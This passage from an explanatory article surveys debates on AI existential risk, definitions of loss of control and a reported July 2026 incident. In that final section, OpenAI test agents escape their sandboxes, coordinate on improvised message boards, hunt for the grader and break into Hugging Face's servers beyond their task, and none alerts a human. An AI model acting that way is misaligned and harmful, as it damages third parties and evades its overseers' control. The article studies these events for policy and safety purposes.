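That increase is odd because every catastrophe caused by a loss of control is also a catastrophe caused by AI, so estimates for the narrower question should have been the same or lower. The gap may have a mundane explanation, such as different people answering each question, or naming a particular route to disaster may have made disaster easier to imagine. In either case, the experts' typical estimate doubled when the wording changed, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

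Nolan calls the researchers' 10% close to Hubinger's estimate, but his estimate covered ten years and theirs had no time limit. If they were thinking of the next century, they were much less worried than he is. They also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and before everything AI agents have done since. Even so, the typical researcher in 2022 was far less pessimistic than the roughly one in six Americans who told Politico's pollsters that the destruction of humanity was almost certain.

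In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how governments regulate it. He is right that a single number depends on an unstated forecast of human behaviour. Two researchers could agree on every technical question and still give 2% and 20%, because one expects strict safety laws and the other does not. Separate estimates for a world with such laws and a world without them would be more informative. Amodei also has a stake in this argument, since Anthropic's reason for existing is that a careful developer can lower the danger. His objection doesn't make the risk small, and a risk that people can change is still worth estimating, just as doctors tell smokers their chance of lung cancer even though smokers can change it.

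The International AI Safety Report does not give its own numerical estimate of the risk. According to Veiga, its 2026 edition calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control "unusually ambiguous". It finds early signs of some of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that would make a loss of control possible. This assessment predates July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

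## Arguments that the existential framing distracts or misleads

Many critics of the extinction warnings object less to the prediction itself than to the effects of making it. They have mostly argued this in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and have seldom set out their reasoning in full. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the most popular objections as numbered premises, without claiming that any one critic holds them all, and concluded that every objection falls short. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The institute would presumably welcome the paper's conclusion, so the replies to the objections are worth checking against other evidence.

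### Attention to present harms

AI already spreads misinformation, makes biased decisions about people and erodes their privacy. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that concentrating on a dramatic threat to humanity "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The journal Nature had made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards the extinction warnings as a diversion tactic. Swoboda and colleagues combine this complaint with another about company profits. On its own it runs roughly as follows:

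1. Talk of extinction leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks.
2. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of the AI that people use now.
3. When companies and politicians do this, they neglect the people AI is already harming.

Swoboda and colleagues dispute the first premise by pointing out that companies have commercial reasons to fix present faults. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. But this shows only that Google reacted to an embarrassment, and a company can fix a faulty product while its executives talk about the distant future.

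The reply to the second premise is stronger. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Politicians can evidently still act on present harms, though nobody knows how many more such laws they would have passed without the extinction warnings.

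As for the third premise, attention isn't fixed, and worry about a very large risk may lead people to think about smaller ones too. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations that work on it had held steady or grown. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do little about a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

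The argument also depends on the premise, often left unstated by those who make it, that the risk of extinction is very small. Mitchell does state it, calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". If that is right, even modest spending on the problem is largely wasted. But someone who puts the chance at one in ten would hardly call the problem a distraction. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) identify this disagreement about the size of the risk as arguably one of the root differences between people who work on present harms and people who work on extinction. They found that the two groups otherwise agree on a good deal, including that regulation is needed and that companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough.

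There is some evidence that the dispute is more about forecasts than values. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and judged that the conclusions in 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, mainly because of different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. However, the podcast favours scientific and technical discussion, and civil rights lawyers might well divide more over values.

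In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price answers Nature's editorial with the safety-engineering rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a limit no higher than the risk of a commercial flight, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who dismisses the danger from AI would need to be about that confident, and Price doubts that Nature's editors had the expertise to be.

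This is a good argument against ignoring the risk, but it doesn't settle how to divide money between preventing extinction and fixing biased software. Price says people should care about both. The rule can also be abused, since a terrible enough imaginary disaster would justify banning almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are personal judgements, like Hubinger's, so the strength of the reply depends on how reliable the experts are.

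### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction argument with three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part twice.

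Each participant in three of the groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about existential threats, another only about present harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests, and a dash means they reported no result for that study.

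| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would matter | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

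Headlines about AI's existential risks made people more worried about existential harms, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reliably make people less worried about anything else. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, a drop of 0.42. The result narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in the larger third study, so it was probably due to chance.

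Participants in these experiments read a few headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated dangers without having to choose between them, as a government with one budget or a newspaper with one front page must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, therefore treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals only. It leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, the choice of experts and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

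In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which is a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title. Testing the larger claim would require comparing grants, parliamentary hearings and news stories before and after a burst of extinction warnings, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

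### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

A second complaint, familiar from the reaction to the September 2026 warnings, is that talk of extinction is good for business. Bristow and colleagues list ways this might work. A product that could end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors and makes the work seem important to recruits. Executives who warn of the danger become the people governments consult. They can then ask for expensive rules that small competitors cannot afford, or for rules about future systems that do not cover today's products. The warnings can have these effects even when they are sincere, so a professor who believes them may help AI companies as much as a cynical executive does.

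Swoboda and colleagues reply to the claim that warnings of existential risk attract investment by noting that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the funding and the warnings. This explanation is simpler, but it doesn't rule out that some investors were more enthusiastic because they heard the technology was powerful enough to be dangerous.

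Defenders of the existential framing answer complaints about the prominence of executives by pointing out that academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 extinction statement. They add that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. The critics still have a point, because coverage can focus on the famous executives even when the list of signatories is varied, and DW's headline about the statement mentioned only them.

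The claim about favourable rules is easier to check, because it can be compared with actual bills. When Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks, he was concerned that it might burden the state's AI companies. The veto concerned only one bill in one state, and a different bill might suit the largest firms very well, but it shows that warnings of catastrophe don't automatically lead to the rules companies want.

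Price adds that people who dislike a warning often attack the motives of whoever gives it, and that decision-makers should ignore such attacks unless they affect the warning's credibility. With AI they sometimes do, because some of the experts giving warnings run AI companies. A sensible listener could give less weight to executives who own shares in these companies and more to researchers who don't, many of whom are also worried.

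### Whether human failings are the real cause

The third argument is that people are the real danger. AI may cause disasters because its designers are careless, its users believe the hype and its regulators look after their friends, and all of this could happen long before anyone builds a superintelligence. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey speaks of "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. In outline:

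1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with some human failing.
2. People can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings.
3. They already have good reasons to do that.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios about superintelligence.

The first premise may be false. Several researchers could each take reasonable steps that become dangerous only when someone combines them, or AI systems could do part of the research themselves. A defender can answer that poor coordination and careless delegation are human failings too. But if every accident with technology counts as a human failing, the premise is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

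The second premise assumes that people can overcome these failings. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this, partly because leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one side must be badly wrong. They accept the third premise. Careful design and competent regulation are worth having whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

The fourth step is the weakest. To know which failings matter most, somebody has to work out how a disaster would unfold, and that means studying the very scenarios the argument dismisses. Pilots' mistakes contribute to many plane crashes, but engineers still study how ice forms on wings. A superintelligence might also leave no opportunity to learn from a first mistake. (A related argument, that people would have many chances to intervene, depends on what a catastrophe would require.)

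### Whether extinction talk moves people to act

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously also think that talking about it is a mistake, because it doesn't persuade the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages, so they couldn't simply call everything important.

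Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues are affiliated with the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They are not neutral researchers, since their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand rules that reduce the risks of AI, including extinction. They have no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail. But Seismic's earlier research had already identified jobs and relationships as promising campaign themes, so the result supported a strategy they favoured.

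Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and one badly received line about an AI therapist was enough to lower the whole mental health theme's score. The scores are relative, so a message can come last and still move some people. Nobody in the survey had to sign or write anything. The researchers' own focus groups give reason for caution about the winning theme, because participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

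The paper offers several psychological explanations for why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things that resemble their own lives. It acknowledges that there is no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms work this way for AI. It also relies on search data showing that few people looked up "AI extinction", compared with a surge of searches about suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. Coxon's widely read resignation post a year later shows that extinction can attract attention, though reading a post is a much smaller commitment than writing to a senator.

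*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a small study of attendees at a Harvard event on the subject. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But they had chosen to attend and nearly all agreed at the start, so the event mostly strengthened existing opinions.

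If Trippenbach and colleagues are right, concern about present harms could support work on existential risk, rather than compete with it as the distraction argument assumes. They hope that anger about these harms will produce safety testing, independent audits and liability laws, which could later help against catastrophic risks. They admit that a campaign about chatbots and teenagers could just as easily produce only an age limit.

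### A rival framing: AI as normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people did not treat as a rival species. They use "normal technology" to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and advise how to treat it. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs.

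A reviewer for the legal website Jotwell admired the label "normal technology" and expected it to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had to explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

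Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI changes the world only when people use it, and that organisations change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Because the argument is about how much AI is used rather than what it can do, it is hard to disprove by pointing to more capable models alone.

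Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that more research could resolve the uncertainty about it. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements could show which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on events that research cannot settle now. They think misalignment resembles the asteroid, and that research may show the risk to be zero. On this view, the sensible response is to gather evidence before restricting anyone's freedom. But a risk that is speculative in this sense can still be large, and it can need attention while the research continues, as an asteroid does while astronomers measure its path.

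Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to stop a dangerous system early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before giving it control of anything important. This is a fair account of how companies grant access to their machines, but it fits less well with the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, since nobody had granted them access to Hugging Face's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the attack did little damage and gave people a chance to correct the fault, which is roughly what their theory predicts.

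The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues for resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI. The paper replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who accepted its position on jobs but not on safety. It describes government action as more "extraordinary" the more that action restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It would rather fund better security in hospitals and power grids and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. It concedes that American governments have been bad at this kind of patient work.

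The AI Futures Project replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The same group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost every task within a few years. The group argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve an official AI tool, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. More importantly, AI companies can use their own models for AI research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The group expects this to produce superintelligence within 2 to 10 years, which could then help remove the remaining obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie in institutions and the physical world, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

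Other critics focus on the comparison with older inventions. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the advanced AI the essay predicts would be highly abnormal, and would at least start a serious public debate about whether it was conscious.

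Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that the two outlooks call for conflicting policies. Releasing model weights openly spreads power among more people and helps defenders, but it could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting access to the weights would do the opposite. They recommend cautiously encouraging open models for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently, although nobody could recall the weights already released.

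## What counts as losing control of an AI system

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to notice a dangerous system early and switch it off, while their critics fear one that nobody could switch off. Many possible failures lie between the two. A company might stop a system only after it had done great damage, or be able to stop it only by ruining its own customers. Researchers and lawmakers disagree about which of these failures to call a loss of control. The definition they choose can determine what companies have to report and when a government may step in.

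### Where the definitions draw the line

In the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues use a strict definition of loss of control, in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are outside anyone's control and people could regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. The 2025 edition used the phrase "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety research group Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a situation would count as loss of control if recovery was very difficult but possible. The new wording includes such situations, but it doesn't specify how much is "extremely costly", or costly to whom.

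The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a much broader definition. It covers the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without mentioning how hard it would be to regain control. Read literally, that includes incidents that have already happened, such as one cited by Stix and colleagues in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database after being told not to change anything. They doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the Code classes loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be able to affect the EU market significantly. They are probably right, but a company has to infer this from another part of the Code.

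A bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is broader still. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions, as most software sometimes does.

Stix and colleagues tried to find a line by looking at what researchers actually write about. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for anyone to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three grades:

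- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. They don't count it as loss of control.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios, all of them human extinction, belong here.

The boundary between the lowest two grades is $1.4 billion of damage. This figure is adjusted for inflation from a 2011 exercise by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. The evidence for this particular number is thin. The same exercise set the threshold at only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The least costly of the 12 scenarios caused about $30 billion of damage, so a boundary of $5 billion or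 $20 billion would have sorted them the same way. None of the 12 is small, possibly because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, grades the warning signs instead of the damage. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the results. They list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Above a baseline of 0, in which nobody has seen any of these, there are five levels:

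| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different products or uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, measurable harm and evidence of concealment |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is spreading at scale |

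Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level, but they report that all seven kinds of behaviour have appeared in experiments, academic research or real use. By their own descriptions, isolated incidents in real use are enough for Level 2. Some of their evidence is weak. They count insecure code as a warning sign, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, but human programmers also write insecure code, and that isn't considered a loss of control over them.

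Jess Whittlestone and H. Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, name three conditions for loss of control: misalignment, incorrigibility and empowerment. These terms usually mean that the system has goals nobody intended, that people cannot correct it, and that it has enough power for this to matter. If all three are required, the test excludes a misaligned system that accepts correction, which the EU Code might include, and an incorrigible system with no access to anything important. Unlike Stix's scale, the test can be applied before any damage occurs.

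Legislators need a clear definition of loss of control because legal duties depend on it. California's Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models are supposed to identify, respond to and report. Officials would learn to ignore these reports if the definition were so broad that they received one for every misbehaving chatbot, but a definition that is too narrow would delay the first report until little could be done.

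A single threshold probably can't determine both when companies must report a failure and when emergency powers apply. A law could require companies to report fairly minor failures, since Stix and colleagues accept that some of these may be early signs of something worse, and reserve emergency powers for the situations that Bengio and colleagues describe. The trigger for reporting also has to be something people can observe at the time. A company can test in advance whether it can shut a model down, but nobody knows the damage in dollars until afterwards. For reporting, the EU Code's wording is the most useful of these definitions, even though it is too broad for most other purposes.

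### Costly or impossible, adversarial or accidental

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats these separately. In the first case, people need a plan for stopping the system and recovering afterwards. In the second, no such plan can help, so only work done beforehand is useful. A power station with a physical switch that no software can bypass might make regaining control possible, though still extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible.

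Whether a loss of control is recoverable depends on the society as well as on the AI. A country that had kept manual controls could regain control of a system that would be unrecoverable in a country that had scrapped them. During an emergency, people who have not yet regained control can't easily tell whether they ever will. Control is also lost in practice if the only way to regain it is so damaging that no government would order it, such as cutting off electricity to a continent.

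Gruetzemacher also distinguishes losses of control by cause. In an adversarial loss, a system intentionally works against the people trying to control it. An accidental loss happens without that intent. For example, people may have depended on AI for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without it. Several systems can also interact too fast for anyone to supervise them, or compete for electricity or money until they exhaust the supply.

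The distinction matters because an adversary adapts to whatever its opponents do, while an accident usually stops once somebody breaks the connection that drives it. An automatic halt followed by a quick restart may therefore suit an accident, but it gives an adversary a second chance. Gruetzemacher then divides each type by how deeply the AI is embedded in important infrastructure:

| | Barely embedded | Deeply embedded |
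|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, less capable | A "nuisance rogue" that resists shutdown but is easy to contain | A swarm of simple programs that copy themselves across many devices |
| Adversarial, highly capable | A system that has just escaped and has no backup copies yet | A power-seeking system that has prepared for attempts to stop it |
| Accidental, slow | Weakened oversight that people can easily restore | "Slow capture", in which people gradually lose control through dependence |
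| Accidental, fast | A cascade of failures, like a sudden market crash | Systems that reinforce one another across several kinds of infrastructure |

The mildest cases fit awkwardly into a scheme meant to cover only catastrophes. The fast, deeply embedded kind of accident is a bigger problem because, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges, it can look like an attack even when no system has hostile aims. The paper doesn't explain how responders would tell the two apart. Watching whether the AI changes its behaviour when somebody tries to stop it may not be enough, since a network of trading programs also reacts to every intervention, simply because prices have moved.

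Bengio and colleagues use a different pair of terms, active and passive. In a passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. In an active loss, the AI itself undermines control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that active loss can be unintentional. An agent that deleted its own monitoring software to free up disk space would therefore count as both active and accidental loss.

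### The definitions applied to four invented cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. In a second case, an automated trading system loses $3 billion in ten minutes before the exchange halts it. In a third, thieves copy a model's weights and run the model on their own computers, where it does whatever they ask. In a fourth, AI systems run a country's food supply, banks and power grid so completely that switching them off would cause a famine.

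| Definition | Bad advice | Trading system | Stolen model | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No | Fits the wording, but they set passive loss aside |
| EU Code, read literally | Yes | Yes | For the developer | Arguable |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a Deviation | Yes by cost, no by description | Unclear | Outside their scope |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | At most a warning sign | For ten minutes | Depends who the "operator" is | Yes |
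| Whittlestone and Hobbs, if all three conditions are needed | No | No | No | Doubtful |

The trading system shows a weakness in the $1.4 billion threshold. Stix and colleagues meant to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt, but they had too little information about the second, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both. A $3 billion loss therefore counts as hard to interrupt even if somebody interrupted it in ten minutes. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face would count as only a Deviation if the damage was as small as Amodei says, however alarming the agents' behaviour was.

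The stolen model's developer has lost all control of it, but the thieves have gained control, so someone still controls it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that control is always relative to a particular person or group, and one group can lose it while another keeps it. In practice, it makes sense to treat this case as theft and misuse, since the police can arrest the thieves and the thieves can still turn the model off. It would become a loss of control if the thieves told the model to spread across the internet and then couldn't call it back.

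A chatbot that gives bad advice is the easiest case to rule out. Someone may die from following the advice, and the company may deserve to be sued, but the company can correct or withdraw the chatbot the same afternoon. A definition of losing control that included this case would cover nearly every fault in an AI product.

### Gradual disempowerment

The economy that nobody dares switch off is a version of "gradual disempowerment", the subject of a 2025 paper of that name by Kulveit and colleagues. They argue that the economy, culture and governments could each stop serving human preferences as AI takes over more of their work. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote.

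People might lose control gradually, without any AI system disobeying an instruction. Today companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need their taxes, which gives ordinary people some power over both. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI weakens that power slightly, and its competitors then have to follow. Each decision is reasonable for whoever makes it, and there may never be an identifiable day when control was lost.

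This is why most of the definitions handle the case badly. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out because it is too uncertain for their method, although they warn that loss of control in general can be a "creeping problem". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will probably emerge gradually, and they distinguish losing control *of* AI, when a system gets past its safeguards, from losing control *to* AI, when people hand it over or can no longer resist. But their warning levels depend mainly on incidents and misbehaviour, so an economy whose AI systems worked perfectly could stay near Level 0 while people lost the ability to run it themselves.

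They compare the handover to the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech to a party that had promised them land and peace, and got a system that existed mainly to preserve itself. The comparison is a little more hopeful than they seem to intend, because the Soviet system collapsed in 1991. In the Safety Report's terms, it was extremely costly to escape but not impossible. An automated economy might be harder to escape, because it might not need people to run it, as the Soviet system always did.

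Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This doesn't require commanding anything in particular, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. The definition helps to answer the objection that nobody controls the world economy now, so there is nothing to lose. A town that wants a hospital can usually get one eventually by voting, raising taxes and hiring builders, though nobody in the town controls the economy. If those methods stopped working, the town would have lost control in this sense.

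The drawback of this definition is that it covers something that happens all the time. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time and needs nothing close to a superintelligence. Their definition best explains what is wrong with gradual disempowerment, but it would be hopeless as a trigger for emergency powers. A law about incidents applies only when there is an event, and loss of control in this sense may not involve one. Regular checks on whether people could still run essential services without AI would probably do more good than a reporting rule.

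### Loss of control without catastrophe, and catastrophe without loss of control

Losing control of an AI system doesn't always lead to existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe can happen without a loss of control. For example, a swarm of simple programs could copy themselves between poorly protected home computers, with nobody commanding them and nobody ever able to remove them all. That would be a permanent loss of control, but if the programs did little more than steal electricity and send spam, most people's lives would go on as before. Gruetzemacher likewise notes that scenarios in which people can never regain control will vary in severity and won't always end in extinction or catastrophe.

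An existential catastrophe could also come from an AI system that obeys every order. A dictator could use one to watch every citizen and crush all opposition for good, which would fit Bostrom's example of permanent enslavement. A terrorist group could ask one to help design a disease that kills everyone. In both cases someone controls the system throughout, and a better off switch would help only if someone other than the dictator or the terrorists could reach it.

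The grades that Stix and colleagues propose make it harder to separate permanence from damage, because Strict loss of control combines permanence with the worst possible damage. A system could take over a prosperous country forever and run it well, perhaps even making it richer. The country's people would never again have a say in how they lived, which some would call an existential catastrophe, but a scale of economic damage would rate the takeover close to zero.

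## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had asked them to, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the break-in was over. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anybody without authorisation. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins during tests of their own models, but these had simpler causes.

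### How a test became an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to give them no access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

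Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In its August technical report, OpenAI disclosed that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Most of the agents ran an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. They rarely gave up, and looked for ways to cheat instead. The isolation failed, and from 8 July agents were exchanging messages and using the internet.

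METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of what the agents did next. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 5% of the agents involved ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public.

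Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grading program would also check how they got the flag, so they went looking for information about the grader. Some thought Hugging Face might have it. On 11 July they began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of source code. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the flags were obtained, so the agents could have handed them in on the first evening and received full marks.

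Many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this but continued anyway, because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another hesitated to attack a real company until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted one.

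### Who noticed, and what stopped it

OpenAI missed at least three warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents in an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, but the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the agents had been working together. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

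Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a detection system that uses AI to sort real alarms from false ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the company counted some 17,600 actions by the agents in two and a half days. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a leading AI lab, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

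On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials the agents had collected, and learned that it had already cancelled some of them because of the attack (Simon Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). By then the FBI already knew about the attack, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026).

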